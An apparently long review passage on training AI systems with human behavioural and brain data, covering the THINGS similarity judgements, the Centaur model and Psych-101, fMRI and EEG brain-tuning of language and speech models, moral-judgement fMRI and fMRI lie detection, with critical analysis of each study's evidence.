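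If the third version clearly beat the first, fourth and fifth, that would show that the neural data were useful. If it didn't, the recordings from the monkeys would help to explain why. If both the monkeys and the decoder named the altered pictures correctly, the recordings contained the useful information and the problem was the transfer method. If the monkeys were right but the decoder was wrong, the correction probably happens in neurons that the electrodes missed or in a later area, and researchers should record there. If the monkeys made the same mistakes as an adversarially trained classifier, their visual system would have little extra robustness to copy.

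## Human judgements and choices as training data

A classifier that resists small alterations to pictures may still sort them differently from people. Researchers can try to correct this without recording brain activity, by asking people to sort pictures and training the classifier on their answers.

Mineault and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to the images used to train classifiers. ImageNet's builders took its category names from a dictionary-like database and found photographs through image searches. Of the 1,000 categories, 90 are dog breeds. Training on ImageNet rewards a classifier for telling one terrier from another, but not directly for representing dogs and fish as more alike than dogs and mops.

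### The odd-one-out task

Researchers often ask people which of three pictures is the odd one out. Someone who picks the muffin from a chihuahua, a wolf and a muffin has implied that the other two are the closest pair. A model can do the same task. It represents each picture as a list of numbers, and the similarity S of two pictures is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The probability that the model treats pictures i and j as the closest pair is

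q(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

If the similarities are 2 for chihuahua and wolf, 1 for chihuahua and muffin, and 0 for wolf and muffin, the model picks the muffin as the odd one out with 67 per cent probability.

The largest collection of such judgements, THINGS, contains 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. The pictures can form about a billion triples, and people have judged less than half a per cent of them. Guessing matches people's answers 33 per cent of the time, and the best achievable score is about 67 per cent because people often disagree with one another.

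*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) showed that a linear transformation of a network's representations, fitted to the THINGS judgements, substantially raised agreement with people on pictures left out of the fitting. It also helped on two datasets in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. Much of the information people use was apparently already in the networks, but wrongly weighted.

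### From a teacher to ten million labels

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used this correction to produce far more training data than people could supply. They began with SigLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and transformed its representation x of each picture into

x′ = Wx + b

They chose W and b so that the model's probabilities q matched estimates of people's probabilities p, by minimising

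average of Σ p · log(p / q) + λ · ‖W − cI‖²

The first term is zero when the probabilities agree. Using probabilities instead of single answers keeps information about which triples people find ambiguous. In the second term, I is the identity matrix and c is the average of W's diagonal entries. This term penalises any change beyond a uniform rescaling, which preserves the fine distinctions that SigLIP had learned. The transformation raised SigLIP's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent.

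Muttenthaler and colleagues then used the corrected model as a teacher. With it, they grouped ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs into clusters. They then assembled 10 million triples, each with two pictures from one cluster and a third from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each triple. Volunteers in their own experiment judged 330 triples in about 45 minutes, so people would have needed about 23,000 hours to judge 10 million. The researchers fine-tuned several other vision models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

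To test the students, the researchers collected a new set of judgements, called Levels, from 473 people, with five people judging each triple. The three pictures in a triple came from three different categories (coarse), a single category (fine) or two categories (boundary). In a control reported in the preprint (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), students copied the same teacher without the correction from human judgements. The table gives the percentage of triples on which the seven student models agreed with the majority of people.

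| Triples | Original models | Copying the uncorrected teacher | Copying the corrected teacher | One person against the majority of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 35–57 | 49–59 | 66–69 | 62 |
| Fine | 41–63 | 55–60 | 59–63 | 66 |
| Boundary | 70–94 | 88–93 | 93–94 | 89 |

The students' coarse scores are higher than the human figure. A majority answer averages out individual quirks, so a model that has learned what most people choose can match it more often than a single person can, without understanding similarity better than people do.

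The control column shows how much the human judgements contributed. ViT-B, an ordinary classifier, rose from 36 to 68 per cent agreement on coarse triples, but 20 of those 32 points came from copying the uncorrected teacher. For DINOv2, a model trained without labels, copying the uncorrected teacher lowered agreement from 57 to 49 per cent, while copying the corrected teacher raised it to 69. The human judgements therefore improved agreement, though their share of the improvement varied a lot between models.

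On a separate set of similarity ratings, fine-tuning improved agreement with people for animals and cars but made little difference for fruit, furniture and vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that THINGS contains too few examples of those three categories.

### Effects on learning and robustness

Agreement with people matters for safety mainly if it helps a model handle unfamiliar inputs. Muttenthaler and colleagues ran three tests of whether it does, fitting a simple classifier on top of each model's representations.

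With only one labelled example per category, fine-tuning improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. DINOv2's accuracy on a dataset of cats and dogs rose 2.7-fold. A second test, BREEDS, uses different subgroups of each category for training and testing, such as different breeds of dog. Fine-tuning helped every model on all four BREEDS datasets. The third test, ImageNet-A, consists of unaltered photographs that models tend to misclassify and people tend to classify correctly. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points, and for a captioning model called CapPa it rose 1.6-fold. If both figures describe CapPa, its accuracy rose from about 16 to 25 per cent.

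These gains are useful, and the data that produced them contained no information about the test categories' labels. But the main comparisons are with the original models, and the control on Levels is a reason for caution about what caused the gains. ViT-B, which gained most on BREEDS, had trained only on ImageNet, so it could probably have learned a lot from any teacher with broader training, corrected or not. The photographs in ImageNet-A also differ from the calculated alterations that fool classifiers, so the results provide little evidence about deliberate attacks.

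The improvement in the models' uncertainty may be at least as relevant to safety. People took longer over triples that divided opinion. Before fine-tuning, the models' uncertainty about coarse triples had almost no correlation with people's response times (−0.01 to 0.18). Afterwards, the correlations were between 0.48 and 0.51, although the models had not been trained on response times.

### Soft labels and attention maps

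Mineault and colleagues regard similarity judgements as a form of process supervision, which means training a model on how an answer is reached as well as on the answer. They describe two related methods.

*Soft labels* record disagreement about a picture's category. If seven people out of ten call a blurred animal a dog and three call it a cat, the training target is 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 1 and 0. The usual loss is −Σ p · log q, where p is the target and q is the model's probability for each category. A model that gives dog 99 per cent and cat 1 per cent has a loss of 1.39, while one that gives dog 70 per cent and cat 30 per cent has a loss of 0.61. With an ordinary label of "dog", the overconfident model would have the lower loss.

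*Attention maps* record which parts of a picture people rely on. In the ClickMe dataset, people click on the parts that matter for recognising an object. Mineault and colleagues report that Lindsey and co-workers trained vision models to concentrate their activity in the same places. The models then relied less on fine, brittle detail, better matched neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, and were more resistant to some adversarial attacks.

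Attention maps seem to be the most direct remedy for a classifier that mistakes a cow on a beach for a camel, because people click on the cow rather than the beach. Similarity judgements can discourage this mistake only indirectly, and soft labels will hardly help if everyone agrees that the animal is a cow. However, clicks are deliberate reports, and people aren't always right about which parts of an image they used. Eye tracking partly avoids this problem.

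### Predicting people across 160 experiments

The same idea can also apply to learning, memory and decisions. Mineault and colleagues recommend building models that predict how people would behave in a wide range of tasks, partly so that developers can see where an AI system's response to something unexpected differs from a person's.

The largest attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain text by hand, including the instructions and every choice participants made. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, covers 60,092 people and 10.7 million choices. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices. They excluded the instructions from the loss, so the training concentrated on what people did.

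Binz and colleagues left Llama's own weights W unchanged and added a small correction to each layer:

Y = XW + α · X · L₁ · L₂

X is the layer's input and Y is its output. L₁ has only eight columns and L₂ has eight rows. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and outputs, the correction needs about 131,000 new numbers, compared with 67 million in W. Together, the corrections were 0.15 per cent of Llama's size, and training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

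The test score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the choice a person made. Reversing the logarithm converts the score into a typical probability, which is easier to read. The cognitive models in the comparison are specialised ones that psychologists use for each task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
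| A familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A choice between three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | No comparison |

Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. Its advantage on new people is moderate, and the comparison favours it somewhat because the cognitive models used one set of parameters for everyone, whereas Centaur could infer an individual's habits from earlier choices in the transcript. The logic result is harder to interpret. The items came from a law school admission test, whose questions normally have five options. If the experiment kept that format, guessing would have done about as well.

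Binz and colleagues also had Centaur do some tasks by itself, feeding its own choices back into the transcript. In a task with two slot machines, it scored an average of 54.1, against 52.8 for people, and explored the less familiar machine about as much as they did. In another experiment, it predicted people's choices with 64 per cent accuracy but an artificial player's choices with only 35 per cent. Human participants had also found the artificial player harder to predict.

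### The claimed fit to brain activity

Binz and colleagues then tested whether training on choices had made Centaur's internal activity more like a brain's. They used fMRI recordings of 94 people who each made 300 choices in a game where one decision leads to another. An encoding model based on Centaur's activity predicted the recordings better than one based on Llama's at every layer they tested. Psych-101 included the game, but neither version of its story. Centaur may therefore have predicted brain activity better simply because it had learned to keep track of rewards and earlier choices in that game.

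The second analysis used data from five people reading 1,000 short sentences. Fine-tuning raised the correlation by 0.007 when pooled across layers (95 per cent confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), but the difference wasn't significant in any single layer. Binz and colleagues meant this mainly as a check that fine-tuning hadn't damaged the existing fit. The evidence supports that, but it is too weak to show that learning to predict choices makes a model more brain-like in general.

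### Does Centaur explain anything?

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues welcome Psych-101 as a resource but dispute the conclusions Binz and colleagues draw from it. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news report carried by Kritik Bakis, Bowers's team found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, where people usually manage about seven, and could be prompted to respond in one millisecond. Bowers compares Centaur and people to a digital and an analogue clock, which can show the same time but work differently.

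The digit result is second-hand but plausible, because a language model can copy anything still in its prompt and its design doesn't limit it to seven items. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh summarise the broader criticism as a lack of severe tests, meaning ones that Centaur would probably fail if it didn't work as people do.

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises another possibility, that Centaur predicts choices in a way that has little to do with the task. For example, many people keep pressing a key they have already pressed several times, so a model could predict many of their choices from the sequence of key presses without using the instructions. Researchers can check for this by deleting the instructions or reversing their meaning, which should change the predictions of a model that depends on them.

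Musslick (2025) distinguishes explanation from simulation. AlphaFold predicts protein structures without modelling how proteins fold, and a simulator of people could be useful without reproducing how they think. It would still have to reproduce the patterns of behaviour found in experiments, including experiments unlike those it was trained on. Musslick concludes that Centaur is a significant step but isn't yet a reliable simulated participant or an accurate model of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether reproducing behaviour is a sign of shared cognitive mechanisms.

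In their original paper, Binz and colleagues had partly answered the point about explanation. They studied an experiment in which people chose between two products using ratings from four experts. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and consult the best expert only to break a tie. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In those cases people had followed a better expert against the majority, so the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of the two strategies. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, the formula's score fell from 181.7 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5.

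The final formula is a real explanation, and Centaur helped to find it. But people and a second model did the explaining, and one simple experiment is a small sample. Binz also defends Centaur as a way to try out experiments on a computer before recruiting participants. That use requires Centaur to be accurate in new situations, so the digit test undermines it more than the lack of a theory does. For instance, a developer who used Centaur to simulate the users of a medical chatbot might conclude that patients would remember a long list of instructions.

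### Choosing tasks where people are ahead

Mineault and colleagues advised researchers to collect human data on tasks where people far outperform AI. Such a gap suggests that people have useful *inductive biases* (built-in or learned tendencies to prefer some solutions over others), which researchers could try to identify. The tasks should also allow many variations and give people and AI systems the same information. Their leading example was ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids change according to a hidden rule and must apply that rule to a new grid. They wrote that AI had still not matched human performance on ARC, despite using enormous amounts of computing power.

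That description is out of date. In December 2024, about a month after the roadmap first appeared, OpenAI's model o3 sharply narrowed the gap on the original puzzles, apparently without any brain data. It scored 87.5 per cent, although it used a very large amount of computing power. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has since released harder versions.

This weakens the criterion in two ways. A gap in scores may close before researchers finish collecting the data meant to close it. The gap also shows only that people have something current systems lack, and more computing power or a different training method may provide a substitute. The advice still makes sense for finding out how people solve such puzzles, but researchers who use it to predict where human data will improve AI need to check it often against the latest systems.

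### What human data adds when scores match

Two systems with the same score can fail on different inputs. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* notes that networks match or surpass people on several benchmarks, but that comparing their strategies still reveals important limits in how networks generalise. The roadmap calls mistakes that no person or animal would make "alien errors". In one example, a Tesla summoned by its owner crashed into a private jet. The roadmap argues that the public wouldn't accept self-driving cars that occasionally swerved into a yard and hit a child, even if they had fewer accidents than human drivers.

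Researchers can measure whether two systems make the same mistakes. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their errors are unrelated, they should both be right or both be wrong on a share of inputs equal to

e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

If the observed share is o, their *error consistency* is

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

The measure is 0 when two systems' errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Two systems that are each 95 per cent accurate should both be right or both be wrong on 90.5 per cent of questions by chance. Testing gets harder as systems improve because there are fewer errors to compare. On 1,000 questions, these two systems would each make only about 50 errors, with two or three in common by chance.

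Human-like errors help when people have to anticipate what a machine will do, as on a road, but they are a disadvantage when a person is checking the machine's work. If a doctor and an AI system each misread 5 per cent of scans and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 0.25 per cent of scans. If their errors are identical, both will be wrong on 5 per cent, and the doctor will catch none of the system's errors. Developers should decide which situation they face before training a system to err like a person.

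Caution is better to copy in both situations. A benchmark usually counts right answers and ignores whether a system would have stopped to ask for help. The response times in Levels suggest that people's hesitation reflects difficulty, but answering slowly about three pictures is very different from deciding to brake or call a colleague. Psych-101 may not provide evidence about such decisions either. Mineault and colleagues point out that many psychology tasks repeat the same conditions for a long time, and they call for experiments that change the conditions and record how people respond. Even then, a cautious choice alone won't show whether someone wanted to avoid harm or only to avoid blame.

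### A study of people in changing conditions

One possible study would use an inspection game on a screen. Participants see a picture of a package and a short description, and decide whether it is safe to load. They can accept it, reject it, or ask for help, which reveals the answer. A correct decision earns one point, a wrong one costs four, and asking earns nothing. Someone whose probability of being right is p should therefore decide alone only if

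p − 4(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.8

The true threshold is slightly higher because the participant also learns something from asking. This gives a standard for caution that doesn't depend on people being wise.

After 90 trials under stable conditions, each person would complete five blocks of 48, without warning that anything might change:

- nothing changes;
- the packages look different but the rule is the same;
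- a background detail that used to predict danger stops doing so;
- new kinds of package appear;
- the rule itself changes.

The most valuable observation is the first decision after the first change, because people who have met one surprise will expect others. Each participant provides only one such decision, so the study needs many people more than long sessions. With 400 people starting on each kind of block, researchers could estimate the share who ask for help to within about 5 percentage points, and detect a difference of about 10 points between two kinds. The full study would need 2,000 people and collect 660,000 decisions. Paying participants the recommended academic rate for 45 minutes each would cost about $24,000. Recruitment should cover several countries, since willingness to ask for help may well vary between cultures.

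The researchers would record choices, response times and requests for help, with confidence ratings on one trial in ten. From these they could work out how many trials people take to recover after each change, whether people ask for help when they are likely to be wrong, and how consistent their errors are with those of current AI systems playing the same game.

They could then train four copies of one model. The first would learn from the correct answers alone, the second from the answers and people's choices, the third from those plus response times and requests for help, and the fourth from the same human data shuffled between trials. One kind of change should appear only in the final test. If the third copy scored more points there than the other three, it would have learned something from people's hesitation that the answers and choices hadn't provided. If people proved as overconfident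 as the models after a change, developers would do better to use the points directly to train models to be cautious.

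## Training AI models on human brain activity

A person's choice reveals little about the reasoning behind it. Two people might both return a lost wallet, one out of honesty and the other because there is a camera above the counter. An AI system trained to imitate them could learn either rule, and the two rules would lead to different behaviour when there was no camera. Response times and explanations narrow down the possible reasons, but people can't always explain their choices and sometimes don't want to.

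Some researchers therefore want to extend process supervision from similarity judgements and clicks to brain recordings. Mineault and colleagues include this among their eight families of proposals and expect it to help with both specification and robustness. The argument has four premises:

1. Behaviour leaves out part of the process that produces it.
2. EEG or fMRI captures some of the missing part.
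3. Developers can train a model's internal activity to match the recordings.
4. A model that matches them is safer.

The wallet example makes the first premise plausible. Recent experiments have mostly tested whether developers can train a model to match recordings, with some success. Much less work has tested whether the recordings contain useful information that behaviour doesn't, or whether a model that matches them is any safer.

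### How brain-tuning works

In 2019 Schwartz and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on brain recordings of people reading a chapter of a book. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) applied the idea to speech in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* and tested it far more thoroughly. They fine-tuned three speech models (Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the part of Whisper that processes sound), each with about 90 million parameters, on fMRI recordings of eight people. Each person listened to 27 stories from a radio programme over 6.4 hours, which produced 11,543 scans per person.

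The procedure has five steps:

1. *Cut up the audio.* The model receives 16 seconds of the story at a time, and the window moves forward a tenth of a second at each step.
2. *Match the scanner's pace.* The scanner takes one image every two seconds, so a filter reduces the model's output to one set of features per scan.
3. *Allow for the slow blood response.* The prediction for each scan draws on the audio of the preceding ten seconds, or five scans.
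4. *Discard noisy voxels.* The researchers keep only voxels that respond consistently.
5. *Predict and adjust.* A new output layer predicts the response of every remaining voxel, and training changes the model to reduce the error.

The usual way to allow for the delay is to give each of the five earlier scans its own weight. If φ(t) stands for the model's features at scan t, the predicted response of voxel v is

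r̂ᵥ(t) = Σₖ wᵥₖ · φ(t − k), for k = 1 to 5

The weights can then fit the rise and fall of the blood response, even if its speed varies across the brain.

Moussa and colleagues found the consistent voxels using a story that each participant heard more than once. The *noise ceiling* is the share of a voxel's variation that the story could in principle explain, estimated from how closely the voxel's responses match across repeats. They kept voxels with a ceiling above 0.4 on a scale of 0 to 1, leaving 30,000 to 50,000 per person. Most were in regions that process language, and the rest in the auditory cortex.

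The loss is the squared difference between the recorded and predicted responses, added up over the voxels that remain:

loss = Σ (rᵥ − r̂ᵥ)²

An ordinary encoding model is fitted by minimising a similar loss, but only the weights w are adjusted. Brain-tuning also adjusts the speech model that produces φ, so the speech model becomes better at representing whatever the listeners' brains were responding to. Moussa and colleagues tuned a separate copy of the speech model for each participant, using 24 stories for training, two to decide when to stop and one for testing.

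### Gains and controls

Brain-tuning raised Wav2vec 2.0's and HuBERT's ability to predict new recordings from the language regions by about 30 per cent. It made no significant difference for Whisper in those regions, or for any of the models in the primary auditory cortex.

The models' predictions also came to depend less on the mere sound of the words. Moussa and colleagues measured this by removing simple acoustic features from a model's activity and checking how far its fit to the brain fell:

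drop = 100 · (B_original − B_remaining) / B_original

For example, if the fit fell from 0.20 to 0.05, the drop would be 75 per cent, and most of the original fit would have come from acoustics. In the language regions, brain-tuning made the drop smaller for all three models, including Whisper.

The tuned models did better on a range of speech tasks, such as identifying which of 46 actions a spoken request called for. The exception was recognising emotions, where one model improved slightly and the other two got slightly worse. The tuning used only 6.4 hours of stories, equivalent to less than 0.7 per cent of the 960 hours of audio on which Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT had originally trained.

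Four controls help to show where the gains came from:

| Training target in place of the matching fMRI | Result |
|---|---|
| fMRI shuffled in blocks, so that it belonged to other parts of the stories | Generally worse than no tuning |
| The audio of the stories alone | About the same as no tuning |
| The internal activity of a speech model with 800 million parameters | Worse fit to the brain, and mostly smaller gains on tasks |
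| The internal activity of Llama 2, a text model with 7 billion parameters | Slightly better than fMRI on the two tasks that fMRI had improved most |

The first two results are good evidence that the models learned something from the listeners' brains. But the Llama result suggests that brain data is less special than it looked, because on those two tasks, training with a text model that anyone can download worked at least as well as training with hours of brain scans. Moussa and colleagues take this as a sign that brain-tuning adds knowledge of meaning, which seems right. But if that is all it adds, developers can get it much more cheaply from a text model.

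The gains also shrank as the speech models got larger while the amount of brain data stayed the same. The largest model tested had only a few hundred million parameters, so if the trend continues, modern systems thousands of times that size would benefit even less. More recordings might compensate, since the gains grew with the amount of data. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports that tuning one model on data from several people at once cut the fMRI data needed to predict a new person's responses to about a fifth.

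These tests measured how well the models recognised words and commands, which is competence rather than safety. The researchers didn't check whether the tuned models were more resistant to deliberate attacks or could indicate when they were likely to be wrong.

### Two languages, and models made worse on purpose

Later work has moved from speech to text. In *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models*, Negi, Oota and colleagues (2025) tuned language models on brain recordings of bilingual people reading stories. Bilingual people seem to represent meaning in much the same way in both languages, so a model tuned on their brain activity might improve in more than one language, and the researchers report that it did. Improvement in more than one language is a stricter test than improvement in a single language, but it is still a test of language skill.

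In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained models to be bad at predicting brain activity, then looked for what else had deteriorated. The models were small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama. They used two sets of brain recordings. In one, eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter* word by word, with 1,211 scans each. In the other, six people read 11 stories, with 4,028 scans each.

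The training had two goals:

total loss = 0.1 · (language loss) + 10 · (brain loss)

The language loss kept the model good at predicting text. For the brain loss, an added output layer learned to predict the brain scans from the model's activity, while a technique called gradient reversal changed the rest of the model to make those predictions fail. The control models went through the same procedure with the scans shuffled, so there was no real link between text and brain activity to remove.

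Merlin and Toneva compared the two kinds of model on more than 200 language datasets. Overall, the models that had lost their fit to the brain did significantly worse, especially on syntax and meaning. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with the *Harry Potter* recordings (p = 0.055). Results for GPT-2 were inconsistent with the other set of recordings, where the procedure had removed less of the fit. A third version, trained to predict brain activity better, improved in every area of language they tested.

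They conclude that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. People's brains respond to grammar and meaning, so removing everything in the model that helps predict those responses also removes a lot of its information about grammar and meaning. The model would then do worse on language tests even if brain alignment itself didn't matter. The shuffled control can't rule this out because shuffled scans carry no information about the text. A better control would use the same procedure to remove whatever predicts some non-brain measure of meaning, such as another language model's activity.

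Merlin and Toneva mention the hope that brain-aligned models will be safer, but they don't test it. Researchers could use Merlin and Toneva's method to reduce a chatbot's fit to recordings from brain regions involved in social reasoning. They could then check whether the chatbot became less honest or easier to manipulate. If it only became less fluent, the link between brain alignment and safety would look weaker.

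### Steering attention with EEG

fMRI is too slow to follow individual words. In the *Harry Potter* recordings a new word appeared every half second, so each scan covered four of them. EEG can keep up, and Short, Basart and Erisken (2026), in *Steering Transformer Attention with Human EEG*, used it to influence a language model without any training at all.

A language model's attention operation gives each word in the text a weight, which determines how much that word affects the processing of the others. Short and colleagues adjusted these weights in the early layers of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using EEG from people who had read the same sentences. A simple adjustment of this kind multiplies each weight aᵢ by a factor mᵢ derived from the EEG and rescales the results so that they still add up to 1:

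aᵢ′ = aᵢmᵢ / Σ aⱼmⱼ

Their factors gave more weight to theta and gamma brain rhythms and less to alpha. Reading comprehension improved by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points. The gains were most consistent when the EEG was averaged over many readers doing a specific reading task. EEG that was shuffled or out of step with the words didn't produce these gains.

A gain of that size means 4 to 14 more correct answers per thousand. The EEG signal helped despite being so noisy, but the method needs recordings from people who have read the same text the model is processing. A developer could hardly collect these for every document a chatbot might see. The developer could train a second model to predict the EEG from the text, but the first model would then be guided by predicted EEG instead of a real reader's. The experiment measured only comprehension, so it too tested performance rather than safety.

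### The null result on moral judgement

*Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) tested whether brain recordings of people making moral judgements could improve a language model's moral judgement. This experiment came closest to a safety question, and it found no benefit.

The recordings came from *Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions* (Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues, 2013). Participants read short scenarios in a scanner and rated how wrong each act was on a scale from 1 to 4. The acts included poisonings, insults, incest and drinking human blood, and participants learned at the end of each scenario whether the person had acted knowingly or by accident.

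Karpov and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and three related models (108 to 864 million parameters) on the fMRI data, the commonsense part of ETHICS (a benchmark of everyday moral questions), or both. They tried several ways of selecting scans from each scenario and did 450 training runs in all. They then measured the models' accuracy on ETHICS and their "brain score", the correlation between recorded brain activity and the activity predicted from the model.

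| Model | ETHICS accuracy, trained on ETHICS only | ETHICS accuracy, trained on both | Brain score before fine-tuning | Brain score, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% | – | – |
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% | 0.271 | 0.273 |

Adding fMRI data to the training didn't consistently improve the models' accuracy or significantly raise their brain scores, which measure how well they predict brain activity. The models also predicted activity in regions linked to moral reasoning no better than in visual regions, which the researchers had included as a control. Because the models never came to match the brain data, the experiment can't show whether matching it would have improved their moral judgement, which is the question that matters for safety.

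The experiment could also have missed a small benefit, because accuracy varied widely between runs. For BERT-large, the reported ranges imply a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. With 16 runs on ETHICS alone and 28 on both, the standard error of the difference in mean accuracy is roughly 2.6 points, so the experiment could reliably have detected a benefit of about 7 points but not one of 2 or 3.

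### Was there too little data?

Karpov and colleagues see their result as a reason to collect more recordings of moral reasoning. *Illuminating the conceptual structure of the space of moral violations* (Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues, 2017) describes the full dataset, which is small. It covers 39 people, 14 of them diagnosed with autism. Each person spent 22 minutes reading and judging 60 scenarios of 22 seconds each. Moussa and colleagues had over 17 times as much recording time per person.

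Limited recording time can't be the whole explanation, because Merlin and Toneva had only about 40 minutes per person in their *Harry Potter* recordings, and that was enough to change how well BERT predicted the brain. The variety of the texts may matter more. A chapter of a novel contains thousands of words in changing contexts, while the moral dataset has 60 scenarios with two possible endings, so at most 120 different texts, all with the same structure. Scanning more people on the same scenarios would reduce the noise but add no new moral situations.

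Compressing the data may also have hurt the results. Koster-Hale and colleagues could tell intentional from accidental harm by the pattern of activity across voxels in one small region, the right temporoparietal junction, which helps people work out what others are thinking. Karpov and colleagues used a version of the data that reduced the whole brain to 1,024 values per scan. That probably left only a handful of values for this region, and averaging within it could have erased the pattern that distinguished the two kinds of harm. Also, no participant read the same scenario twice, so they couldn't calculate a noise ceiling from repeats and discard unreliable voxels, as Moussa and colleagues did.

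Another possibility is that the recordings contained little about morality that the models couldn't learn from text or behaviour. Wasserman and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They had people online rate each act on qualities such as how disgusting or weird it was, with about 50 raters for each quality. A simple clustering of the ratings separated harmful acts from impure ones almost perfectly, misplacing only one of the 24 harmful acts. The brain recordings showed where in the cortex people represent the distinction, which is useful to neuroscientists, but a developer who only wanted a model to make the distinction could have used the ratings.

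The null result is therefore only weak evidence against training on brain data in general. It does show that adding a small, convenient dataset to a standard training procedure isn't enough.

### Can a scanner reveal a lie?

Brain data would be most valuable for safety if it could expose states that people hide, such as an intention to deceive. Researchers have tried to detect lies with fMRI for more than twenty years, and the best-known reported accuracies are high. In a 2005 experiment, Kozel and colleagues had volunteers take either a ring or a watch in a mock theft and then deny having taken anything. They developed a method on 30 people and tested it on another 31, correctly identifying the stolen object for 90 per cent of the second group.

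In 2011, Ganis and colleagues tested whether people could defeat such methods. Their participants concealed that they recognised certain information. The scans identified all the deceivers when they did not try to interfere, but only 33 per cent once they had learned to make tiny, invisible movements of a finger or toe whenever an irrelevant item appeared. The movements gave the irrelevant items some significance too, which largely removed the difference that the method relied on.

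Countermeasures matter less for training AI than for interrogating suspects, because volunteers who provide the data have no reason to cheat. The more troubling problem is that if wiggling a toe can hide a lie, the scans were probably detecting something like attention or significance, which often accompanies lying in the laboratory but isn't the same as lying. The volunteers had also been told to lie, so they weren't really deceiving anyone. A model trained to match their brain activity might learn to represent effort or recognition and nothing specific to dishonesty.

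False alarms are another problem when lies are rare. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90 per cent of lies and 90 per cent of true statements, and one statement in a hundred is a lie. Among 10,000 statements, it would flag 90 of the 100 lies and 990 true statements, so only about 8 per cent of its alarms would be correct. A model trained on those labels could learn that much honest speech is deceptive.

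Researchers have had similar trouble applying results from one situation to another. *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions* describes an attempt to train classifiers to read people's intended actions from fMRI. The classifiers worked when researchers trained and tested them in the same context, even if people had different reasons for choosing the action. They failed across contexts, and there was some evidence that the regions examined contained no context-independent signal. Intending to press a button is much simpler than intending to mislead a colleague. If even the simpler intention looks different in a new context, a "deception signal" from one laboratory game is unlikely to cover deception in general.

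Detecting deceit in people's brain recordings wouldn't reveal deceit in an AI system. The recordings could at most help developers discard dishonest human ratings or give a model a more human-like representation of honesty. A model that represents honesty well could still lie, because lying well also requires knowing what is true.

### The proposal for brain-trained foundation models

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) proposes a much larger role for brain data. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, learn mainly from what people write, say and do. Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, calls these observable actions A(t) and the brain activity that produces them B(t). Since all voluntary actions originate in the brain, A(t) is a kind of projection of B(t). Brain imaging provides an imperfect approximation of B(t), called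 B*(t). Donoso hypothesises that B*(t) contains elements of B(t) that never appear in A(t).

Donoso sorts the weaknesses of current models into four levels: perception, valuation (representing human values), execution (reasoning and planning) and integration (forming coherent concepts). Donoso argues that these weaknesses arise partly because human-generated data is superficial, and that signals from suitable brain regions could help correct them. Because brain data is scarce and expensive, it would supplement ordinary data at a few valuable points in training. One method, *reinforcement learning from human brain*, extends the current practice of rewarding models according to people's ratings. The other, *chain of thought from human brain*, extends the use of worked examples of human reasoning.

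The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments with either method. Its strongest practical point is that recordings may become more useful over time, because neuroscientists who learn to interpret a new signal can look for it in old data.

The step from B(t) to B*(t) is the weak part of the argument. A brain almost certainly contains information that its owner's actions don't reveal, but that doesn't mean fMRI captures the relevant part. The extra information in a scan might concern drowsiness or a wandering mind. Even relevant information would help only if it were hard to get elsewhere, and the Llama control suggests that text models already contain much of what brain-tuning has added so far. Some of the weaknesses on Donoso's list may also disappear without brain data, as much of the gap on the original ARC puzzles apparently did.

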